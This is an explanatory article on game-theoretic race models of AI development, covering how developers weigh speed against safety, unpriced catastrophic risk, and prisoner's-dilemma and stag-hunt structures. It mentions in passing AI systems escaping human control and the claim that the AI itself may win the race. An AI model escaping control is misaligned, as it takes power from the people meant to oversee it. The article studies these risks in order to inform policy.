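# Race models of AI development when safety costs and catastrophic risk are left unpriced

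## What a race model contains, and who bears the cost of a disaster

A race model of AI development uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The players are AI developers, which may be companies, research teams or countries. Each gains by reaching a powerful system before the others and can get there sooner by taking less care. Economists and political scientists build these models to work out how much care the developers will take and which rules might make them take more.

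In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The obstacle, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), is that a firm may see no point in holding back when it expects its competitors to carry on at full speed. Whether this reasoning is right depends on the firm's payoffs, especially on how much of a possible catastrophe it counts as its own loss. Modellers make quite different assumptions about that share.

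### The parts of a model

The players in a race model can be countries, labs or teams. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has two countries, meant to represent the United States and China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) mostly uses three competing labs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest model of the family, allows any number of teams.

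Each player then chooses between speed and safety. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a player chooses either a baseline programme or an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* pick a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose only a development speed, from a full pause to a full sprint, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. A developer can therefore gain safety by investing in it or by waiting, depending on the model. Either way, it takes money, computing power or time, and some authors call this safety cost the "alignment tax".

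A race model also needs a rule for who wins. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. Other rules let luck affect the outcome. Under Gan's calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

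The winner collects the first-mover prize, which is how much more the first to arrive gets than the second. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets the second mover's payoff at roughly zero, which makes the race winner-take-all. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the second country gains something from adopting the technology later. The actual size of the prize is disputed.

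The last part of a race model is the disaster, such as a loss of control over an AI system. Some models give it a single probability. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that wins with safety level *s* succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Models that run through time instead use a hazard, which is the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. By Gan's conversion, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability of catastrophe that year about 11 percent. The probability is lower than the sum because the disaster can happen only once.

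### One payoff, and the fraction of the loss inside it

A single formula captures what most of these games have in common. A developer's payoff *U* is

*U* = *pV* − *k* − *φqL*

where *V* is the first-mover prize and *p* the developer's chance of winning it, *k* is the safety cost, *q* is the chance of a disaster, and *L* is the loss that a disaster would inflict on everybody taken together. The Greek letter *φ* (phi) stands for the fraction of *L* that this developer counts. More care lowers *q*, but it also lowers *p* and raises *k*.

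When the disaster loss is **unpriced**, *φ* is 0 and the loss does not appear in the developer's payoff. With **own loss counted**, *φ* is the developer's share of the damage. With **full cost counted**, *φ* is 1.

Suppose a lab is considering a shortcut, such as skipping a round of tests. The shortcut adds 10 percentage points to its chance of winning a prize worth 100, an expected gain of 10. It also adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cause total losses of 10,000, including 100 for the lab itself. If the disaster is unpriced, the lab counts none of this loss and takes the shortcut. If it counts only its own loss, the added expected loss is 1 percent of 100, or 1, so it still takes the shortcut. It refuses only if it counts everyone's losses, because the added expected loss is then 1 percent of 10,000, or 100, which exceeds the expected gain.

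Both treatments give the same result in this case, and that result doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. The lab would turn down the shortcut only if its own loss exceeded 1,000, ten times the prize. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it may never have that much at stake.

The other 99 units of expected damage are an externality, a cost that one party's decision puts on others. A standard example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Tan points out that a conventional polluter leaves the whole cost to a third party, whereas a developer who causes a global AI catastrophe suffers it too. There is still an externality, because in Tan's two-player game each side loses *D* in a disaster and counts only that loss, while the social cost is 2*D*, so *φ* is one half. Each of Gan's three racing labs counts a third of the hazard that its speed adds. These fractions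 are larger than the 1 in 100 of the shortcut example because both totals cover only the racers, and including bystanders would make them smaller.

Economists judge a race by comparing it with the choice of a social planner, an imagined decision maker who maximises everyone's welfare. Gan's main comparison is with a narrower benchmark, a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff. He notes that this differs from a social optimum because it leaves out consumers and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes.

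A planner would also value the prize differently. If the lab's extra 10 points come entirely from a rival's chances, the shortcut only moves 10 units from one lab to the other, and society gains nothing. Suppose the disaster would cost society 500 instead of 10,000, making the expected damage 5. A lab that counted all of that damage would still take the shortcut, because it gains 10, but the planner would reject it. Charging developers the full cost of a disaster therefore corrects one distortion, but labs still have an incentive to take risks to win the prize from a rival.

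Most AI race models count only the developer's own loss from a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose their future profits in a disaster, and the two economists note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and they may keep racing even when reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most human cognitive work) has negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

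The chance of disaster, *q*, depends on what all the developers do. Her explanation shows more clearly than the formula that each developer's decision depends only on the part of *q* it can change. A lab may count its own destruction as an enormous loss and still see little reason to be careful if it believes a rival will take the risk anyway.

In a fourth case, which does not fit on the scale from 0 to 1, only the careless developer gets hurt. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) make this their main assumption in *To regulate or not*. A player who ignores safety may suffer a personal setback and lose its accumulated payoffs, with a probability that rises in proportion to how often it cut corners. In a supplement, they consider setbacks that spread to others and report that their results still hold. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a recent variant in which both companies build up private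 risk through unsafe choices, but only the winner, or tied winners, can suffer the setback.

If the same shortcut risks a setback that costs the lab 100 and nobody else anything, the lab again counts an expected cost of 1. This time that is the full expected cost, so there is no catastrophic-risk externality, and whatever goes wrong in such a race comes from the contest itself. A finding about this kind of race does not automatically apply to one in which a single lab's mistake ruins everyone.

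### Equilibrium, dilemma and stag hunt

Now two labs, rather than one, can take the shortcut. They start with equal chances of winning the prize of 100. If only one takes the shortcut, its chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points and the other's falls by the same amount. In the first three columns below, each lab that takes the shortcut adds a separate 1 percentage point of disaster risk. The entries are one lab's expected payoff, excluding safety costs.

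| What the labs do | Unpriced | Own loss of 100 counted | Full cost counted | Own loss of 2,000 counted, first shortcut brings the whole risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only this lab takes the shortcut | 60 | 59 | −40 | 40 |
| Only the rival takes it | 40 | 39 | −60 | 20 |
| Both take it | 50 | 48 | −150 | 30 |

If each lab itself loses 100 in a disaster, a lab does better by taking the shortcut whether its rival holds back (59 against 50) or takes it too (48 against 39). The rival faces the same payoffs, so both take the shortcut and get 48 each, when they would have got 50 each by holding back. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back.

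In the unpriced column, both labs also race, but each gets the same payoff as it would if both held back. Their payoffs include none of the damage, so they have no reason to want a truce unless racing also costs them money. Labs that count even a small loss of their own do have a reason to want an agreement. When each lab counts the full damage, holding back is best whatever the other does, and no agreement is necessary.

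In the last column, the labs' own loss is now 2,000, and the first shortcut adds the whole extra point of risk, so a second does no further harm. A lab does better to hold back if its rival holds back (50 against 40) and to race if its rival races (30 against 20). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, but both labs prefer mutual restraint. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

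The large loss produces a stag hunt only because the second racer adds less danger than the first. If each shortcut still added a separate point of risk, a lab with 2,000 to lose would hold back whatever the other lab did. Abraham and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which one accelerating country is enough to bring the entire catastrophic loss on both.

The same rivalry can contain both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, gives nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose building them costs 1 and lets a country take 2 from an unarmed opponent. Each side is then better off building them, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Under mutually assured destruction, deciding whether to fire them can be a stag hunt. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest between states for superintelligent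 AI a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt matters for policy. Players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma will break a promise of restraint even when they fully expect the other side to keep it, so restraint requires a change in their payoffs. In a stag hunt, it can be enough for each player to be confident that the other is holding back.

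### What AI models add to the patent race

Economists developed most of this framework around 1980 to study firms competing for a patent. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), identical firms each make one investment in research. The investment determines the firm's hazard rate, which is the rate at which it makes the discovery, and the first firm to finish wins a prize. Loury found two kinds of waste. Each firm ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' expected profits, so it spends more than would be best for the group. Too many firms also enter. An extra competitor makes each firm spend a little less, but the invention still arrives sooner.

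Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that competition in research can push innovation past the socially optimal level. They warned of "excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking". By risk-taking they meant betting on uncertain projects, which firms did less than was socially optimal, whereas risk in the AI models is the chance of a disaster.

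In Loury's model, past research gives a firm no advantage today, so no firm can pull ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let experience accumulate. They showed that a firm with even the slightest head start can then drive its rival out of the race, unless the rival can leapfrog it, for example because the leader sees the rival's progress only after a delay. Christopher Harris and John Vickers extended this work in 1985 and 1987 with models in which firms watch each other and those that fall behind become discouraged.

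None of these patent models includes a disaster, so as models of AI development they leave catastrophic risk unpriced. The most a firm can lose is the money it spent, and it can hurt its rivals only by beating them. Drew Fudenberg, an author of the 1983 paper, published a new race model with Koh in 2026. They say it differs from the earlier models by including a disaster hazard common to all racers. One racer's haste can end every racer's profits, including its own.

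When developers would share a disaster, excessive speed raises the chance of ruin instead of just wasting research budgets. The firms in Loury's model would already have profited from agreeing to spend less, and a shared disaster gives developers their own survival as a further reason to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh draw on the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that rivalry can produce mutual restraint when both sides want to avoid the same bad outcome.

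## A single choice between caution and acceleration

Abraham and colleagues built a race model for RAND, an American policy research organisation, to give policymakers a neutral way to compare strategies. The model needs only four numbers. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between caution and acceleration, and exactly one of them then develops AGI.

The first country to develop the technology receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, the value of adopting it later. If both run the same programme, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the catastrophic risk. In the general payoff formula, *c* replaces *φqL*, the chance of a disaster times the damage that the country counts.

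### The dividing line

One country's expected payoffs are as follows, and the other's mirror them.

| This country's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerates | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, both entries in the right-hand column contain −*c*, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the danger. This term cancels when the two entries are compared, so accelerating is better by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which we call the racing gain, *g*. A country in this model therefore accelerates if its rival does, however terrible the catastrophe.

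If the rival is cautious, accelerating brings the same gain *g* but also brings on the cost *c*. When *g* exceeds *c*, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. When *c* exceeds *g*, the best choice is to match the rival, so mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both Nash equilibria.

Let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, and winning is worth 80 more than losing, so *g* is 24.

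| What the countries do | *c* = 0 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 84 | 74 | 54 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 36 | 26 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 50 | 30 |

With *c* at 0, both countries accelerate and lose nothing by doing so. With *c* at 10, they still accelerate, but each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both were cautious, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With *c* at 30, the game is a stag hunt, because a country whose rival is cautious gets 60 by being cautious too and only 54 by accelerating.

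The cost has to exceed 24 for this to happen. Accelerating raises the chance of winning by only 30 percentage points, so the gain from racing is 30 percent of the 80 that separates winning from losing. If the cautious side won 40 percent of the time, that gain would fall to 8, and a cost of 10 would make the game a stag hunt. Raising the second mover's payoff *B* from 20 to 60 would instead halve the gain from 24 to 12.

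In a stag hunt, each country's best choice still depends on what it expects the other to do. With *c* at 30, a country gives up 6 by accelerating against a cautious rival and 24 by staying cautious against an accelerating one. Caution is therefore the better choice only if the country is more than 80 percent sure that its rival is cautious. In general, the required confidence is *g*/*c*, which is close to certainty when the cost only just exceeds the gain and falls to 24 percent when *c* reaches 100.

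These results depend on the players' own losses. Suppose *c* is 10 for each country and acceleration also imposes an expected loss of 500 on the rest of the world. The countries' payoffs do not change, so both still accelerate. If each country counted the total loss of 520, including its rival's 10 and the world's 500, the game would become a stag hunt. A country would then choose caution if it were at least 5 percent confident that its rival would too. Mutual acceleration would still be an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate cannot prevent the damage by holding back.

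That last result comes from the assumption that one accelerating country is enough to cause the whole catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work might change. Tan goes further and argues that the prospect of shared ruin never deters either side.

### When the countries choose again and again

Governments revise their programmes as they learn more, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI arrives with a fixed probability *r*. If it arrives, the countries receive the payoffs in the matrix and the game ends. If it doesn't, each collects an interim return from incremental progress in AI, and they choose again.

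Suppose each country must keep to one programme until AGI arrives. Write *I*(caution) for the interim return per round when both are cautious, and *I*(cheat) for the return to a country that accelerates alone. Mutual caution is then stable if

*r*(*g* − *c*) < (1 − *r*)[*I*(caution) − *I*(cheat)].

With *g* at 24, *c* at 10 and a 10 percent chance of arrival in each round, joint caution has to yield about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. Without such an advantage in interim returns, repeating the game doesn't change the result, which again depends on whether *g* exceeds *c*.

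Countries can do better if they respond to each other's past behaviour. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay cautious until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. A country that cheats gets one round's head start, and this wins it the racing gain only if AGI happens to arrive in that round. With *I*(race) for the interim return when both accelerate, the condition for lasting caution can be written as

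*c* + [(1 − *r*)/*r*][*I*(caution) − *I*(race)] > *rg* + (1 − *r*)[*I*(cheat) − *I*(race)].

The left side is what a player loses by starting a permanent race, and the right side is what it gains in the round when it cheats. If the interim returns are equal, the condition reduces to *c* > *rg*. The example with a cost of 10 was a prisoner's dilemma when played once, but under repeated play caution holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below about 42 percent. At 10 percent, the head start is worth only 2.4.

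Cooperation is therefore weakest when AGI looks close. The model keeps *r* fixed, but Abraham and colleagues note that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If both countries could foresee when *r* would become too high for restraint to last, the threat of punishment would stop working even before then. Cooperation fails for the same reason in a race with a known last round. Nobody can be punished after the last round, so nobody cooperates in it. Knowing this, nobody cooperates in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

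The interim returns can also discourage caution. Suppose joint acceleration yields 4 a round, joint caution yields 2, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round. The countries expect nine rounds of interim returns, so acceleration brings them 18 more before AGI arrives. They would then prefer joint acceleration to joint caution even if it led to a loss of 10 at the end.

A threat to retaliate also works only if each country notices when the other accelerates. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize verification, while Fudenberg and Koh model rivals who watch each other and adjust their speed continuously.

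Repeated play does not promote cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Repeated play, destabilising "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

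### How likely doom must be to change the game

Katzke and Futerman argue that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence. Many people who expect a race between states treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman try to refute them on their own assumptions. They reason that if superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. A rival facing permanent subjugation would also have reason to attack before the project was finished. They add that even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow their own government.

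In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that the other will. From payoff gaps like this, they conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They also expect the data centres for such a project to be easy to observe, though they acknowledge that distributed training or more efficient algorithms could change this.

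The weak point is the lone racer's payoff of 2. The two researchers describe dangers that are reasons to think a lone racer would do badly, but they do not estimate how badly. If that payoff were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

In another example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control and endangering human survival. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, ending in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival rates all these outcomes as equally bad, since it gives no extra weight to the extinction of everyone else. It therefore builds, because 10 percent is the lower risk.

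*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, calculates the point at which the game changes. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds an AI it can control gets *W*, and its rival loses the same amount. The winner loses control with probability *q*, in which case both sides get the doom payoff *D*, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

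A side that builds while its rival abstains can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss. This falls below 0, the payoff from mutual restraint, once

*q* > *W*/(*W* + |*D*|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of doom exceeds 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Hunter Ash, whose argument the essay answers, wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That figure is right only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

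The threshold applies to a country whose rival has stopped. Such a country cannot lose the race, so the threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be. But fear of losing matters a great deal to a country that is unsure whether its rival has stopped. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and its chance is 12 percent, a country should stop only if it is at least 81 percent confident that its rival will. If the chance of doom is 20 percent, 44 percent confidence is enough.

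Crossing the threshold makes an agreement possible, but not safe to rely on. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the essay, thinks any arms-control agreement would be unstable because breaking out of it is too easy. Crossing the threshold does not resolve his objection, because he doubts that either side could be confident enough in the other.

Restraint also means different things in the essay and the RAND model. In the RAND model, both cautious countries keep working, and one of them still collects *A*. In the essay, both sides stop and nobody gets anything. Anyone arguing for a complete halt therefore has to accept losing a prize that a slower pace would preserve.

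Readers of the essay questioned the ratio between *W* and *D*. One argued that *W* might be larger, because winning could mean using the resources of the reachable universe for one's own values, which could outweigh the loss of everyone alive. The reader also said that fast progress could save an individual decision maker from ageing and death. The essay's author replied that most decision makers are not utilitarians and that governments do not weigh life extension, but allowed that the heads of AI labs might.

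The reader also thought that losing to a rival with similar values would be much less bad than total defeat. The author agreed, and noted that when losing is less bad than winning is good, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause if the chance of doom is very low. For example, if losing is half as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, both sides prefer the race when the chance of doom is below about 2.7 percent.

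A further exchange concerned the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause doom. If the loser's AI could also escape control, a second builder would add to the danger, and abstaining could become the best choice whatever the rival did. If each AI has an independent 20 percent chance of failure, and *W* is again 1 and *D* is −9, a side whose rival is building has an expected payoff of −2.6 if it abstains and −3.24 if it also builds.

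Mutual racing is an equilibrium of both games, so the fact that companies and countries are racing does not show which one they are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. She compares the race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether treasure or soldiers are inside. Seeing other cities pull in horses is a poor reason to want the biggest one. In 2023 she argued in *Time* that the AI itself may win this race.

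### A leader, a laggard and a moratorium

The models so far treat the two sides as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one state a lead and ask when both would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. A safe victory is worth 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *w*, where *w* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1 (winner-take-all). Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, based on surveys of AI experts, while pausing carries no such risk. Each side loses *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be greater than the value of winning.

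They call *C* a public cost because it falls on both the developer and the rival. Their companion essay, *The Selfish Moratorium*, contrasts this with a missile or a warhead, which does its primary harm to the enemy. But "public" here covers only the two players. Each state counts its own loss *C*, and the game leaves out effects on third countries.

The researchers divide the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause whatever the other does. When the two states are equally capable, the formulas put the boundaries at these values of *C*:

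| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The world of Trust lies between the two values. Both boundaries fall when the winner's advantage is smaller or technological uncertainty is greater. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, however, somebody always wins, and greater uncertainty only makes the outcome depend less on capability and speed and more on luck. Their result on uncertainty is therefore better evidence about unpredictable races than about technologies that may never arrive.

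The fourth world, Subversion, requires a leader and a laggard. Suppose the stakes are winner-take-all, uncertainty is low, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both adopted the same policy. For any *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The leader is likely enough to win safely that it prefers not to gamble, while the laggard accepts the danger for a better chance of winning.

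The case for a moratorium generously assumes that when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win safely and neither loses anything from the delay. A state that expected a pause to postpone the benefits for decades, or to cancel them, would agree to one only if *C* were higher.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states' perception of *C* is rising. They cite open letters from AI researchers, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they do not measure how a government would weigh a catastrophe against a victory. *The Selfish Moratorium* itself concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

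A reader of that essay objected that China mostly wants to spread cheap models through its economy, and that the race is largely an American idea. If so, it matters even more whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because only in that game would the United States gain by racing against a rival that was holding back.

### Which conclusions carry over to firms

Public debate often applies the "prisoner's dilemma" label to companies as well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow development. The signatories say competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September, AI executives and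 researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

Being unable to slow down alone is a feature of both games, so it does not make the contest between labs a prisoner's dilemma.

The arithmetic of the RAND matrix applies to any two players, including firms, but the value of *c* changes. A government may count the deaths of its citizens, while a company may count only the loss of its business. Suppose acceleration brings an expected loss of 30 to a country and only 10 to the lab responsible. With the same prizes and odds as before, two governments would be in a stag hunt and two labs in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the technology and the danger were the same. The people who run a lab would also die in an extinction, so *c* could rise again if they let their fear of that guide the company.

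Katzke and Futerman's argument applies poorly to companies because it depends on states that put survival above everything else and on rivals that might go to war to stop a project. A company that comes second can lose its market without being conquered, and its competitors cannot attack its data centres.

These models also have only two states, while there are more than two AI firms. Suppose a lab will hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that no rival is accelerating, and it is 95 percent sure of each rival independently. It can hold back with four rivals but not with six, because its confidence that none of them is accelerating falls from 81 to 74 percent. Interim returns may also make restraint harder. A lab that releases stronger models sooner may earn more each year, and in the repeated game, higher returns from joint acceleration can remove any reason for a truce.

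Unlike states, companies are subject to a government that can change their payoffs. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change theirs when national survival is at stake. A law that covers two labs can penalize either one for accelerating. In the example with a *c* of 10, a penalty of more than 14 would make caution the best response to a cautious lab, and a penalty of more than 24 would make it best whatever the other lab did. Such a law would not bind a competitor abroad, and Axios reported that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

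## Racing to the Precipice: skill, safety and enmity between teams

In the games between two countries, a player either accelerates or stays cautious. Real projects can also cut just a few corners, such as skipping one test in ten to save a week. *Racing to the Precipice* allows for this by letting each team choose how much care to take. Armstrong and colleagues wrote the paper in 2013 as a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Roussel and colleagues describe it as foundational, and other researchers have since extended it in several directions.

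Each team has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could build a powerful AI if it took no precautions. *c* is random, with all values between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest *c* minus *s* wins. The probability that no disaster follows is the winner's *s*, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

Taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one point, so *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. The best possible team taking every precaution ties with the worst possible team taking none when *μ* is 1, and beats it by three points when *μ* is 4.

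A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds AI safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds AI safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the **enmity** between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who builds safe AI. At 0.4, a rival's safe victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it is just as bad. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

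### How much care the leader can take

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake it, the rival has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If the rival accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

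(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, or total safety if Δ is at least *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.6, which would give it a higher payoff than the 0.4 it would get by losing. When the leader chooses 0.4, the rival would have to go below 0.2 to win, and losing already gives it a payoff of 0.2.

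The more capable team always wins this race, and the weaker one matters only because it could overtake. In this example, a lead of 0.5 would remove the danger entirely. If the teams are tied, either could win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they undercut each other until no precautions are left and disaster is certain.

That result is much bleaker than the one in Abraham and colleagues' game, where a bad enough catastrophe makes mutual caution stable because a country can race only by bringing on the full catastrophic harm. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a tied team can turn an even chance of winning into a certain win by accepting a tiny extra risk, so mutual caution is unstable unless the teams don't care who wins.

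### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. In the first of these cases, a team doesn't even know its own capability. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the expected gain is *εes*/*μ*. But the team also takes an extra risk *ε* in races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) exceeds 1, every team chooses total safety.

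With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risks because they need the speed, but even the strongest possible team is no more careful than it would be if it knew nothing.

When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety is Δ/*e*, as derived above, so the risk depends on Δ, the capability gap between the top two teams. This gap averages *μ*/(*n* + 1). With two teams, full enmity and *μ* at 1, the average gap and the average safety level are both one third, so two races in three end in disaster.

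The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

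The race is safer when skill matters more, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. It is also safer when enmity is lower. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, since the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in skill than if there were only two. The exception is with private information, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 4, where going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 5 to 4 percent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the winner among five is rarely weak.

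Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams have no information about skill. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on the other parameters. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if all the teams are weak, whereas with public information the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in skill. When *μ* is already large, doubling it cuts the risk in a two-team race to a quarter with private information, but only to about half with public information. Public information can be safer, however, when skill matters little and enmity is moderate, as in the third row.

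Armstrong and colleagues recommended steering research towards approaches in which carelessness gains little speed. They also suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They were less sure about secrecy, because it can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs. The abstract of the published version adds that the results would first have to persist in more realistic models, a caveat missing from the original.

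### The loss from a disaster is already part of enmity

In this model, a team's enmity is how much more it values winning than losing, divided by how much more it values winning than a disaster. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to a team, a rival's safe victory is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −*D*. Enmity is then 100/(100 + *D*), so a team that considers a disaster worse has lower enmity, even if it likes its rivals no better.

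The table below applies this to two teams that know each other's capabilities, with *μ* at 1.

| What each team counts | *D* | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prize that the winner forfeits | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| A further loss of its own | 100 | 0.5 | 42% |
| A much larger loss of its own | 900 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Everyone's losses | 9,900 | 0.01 | 1% |

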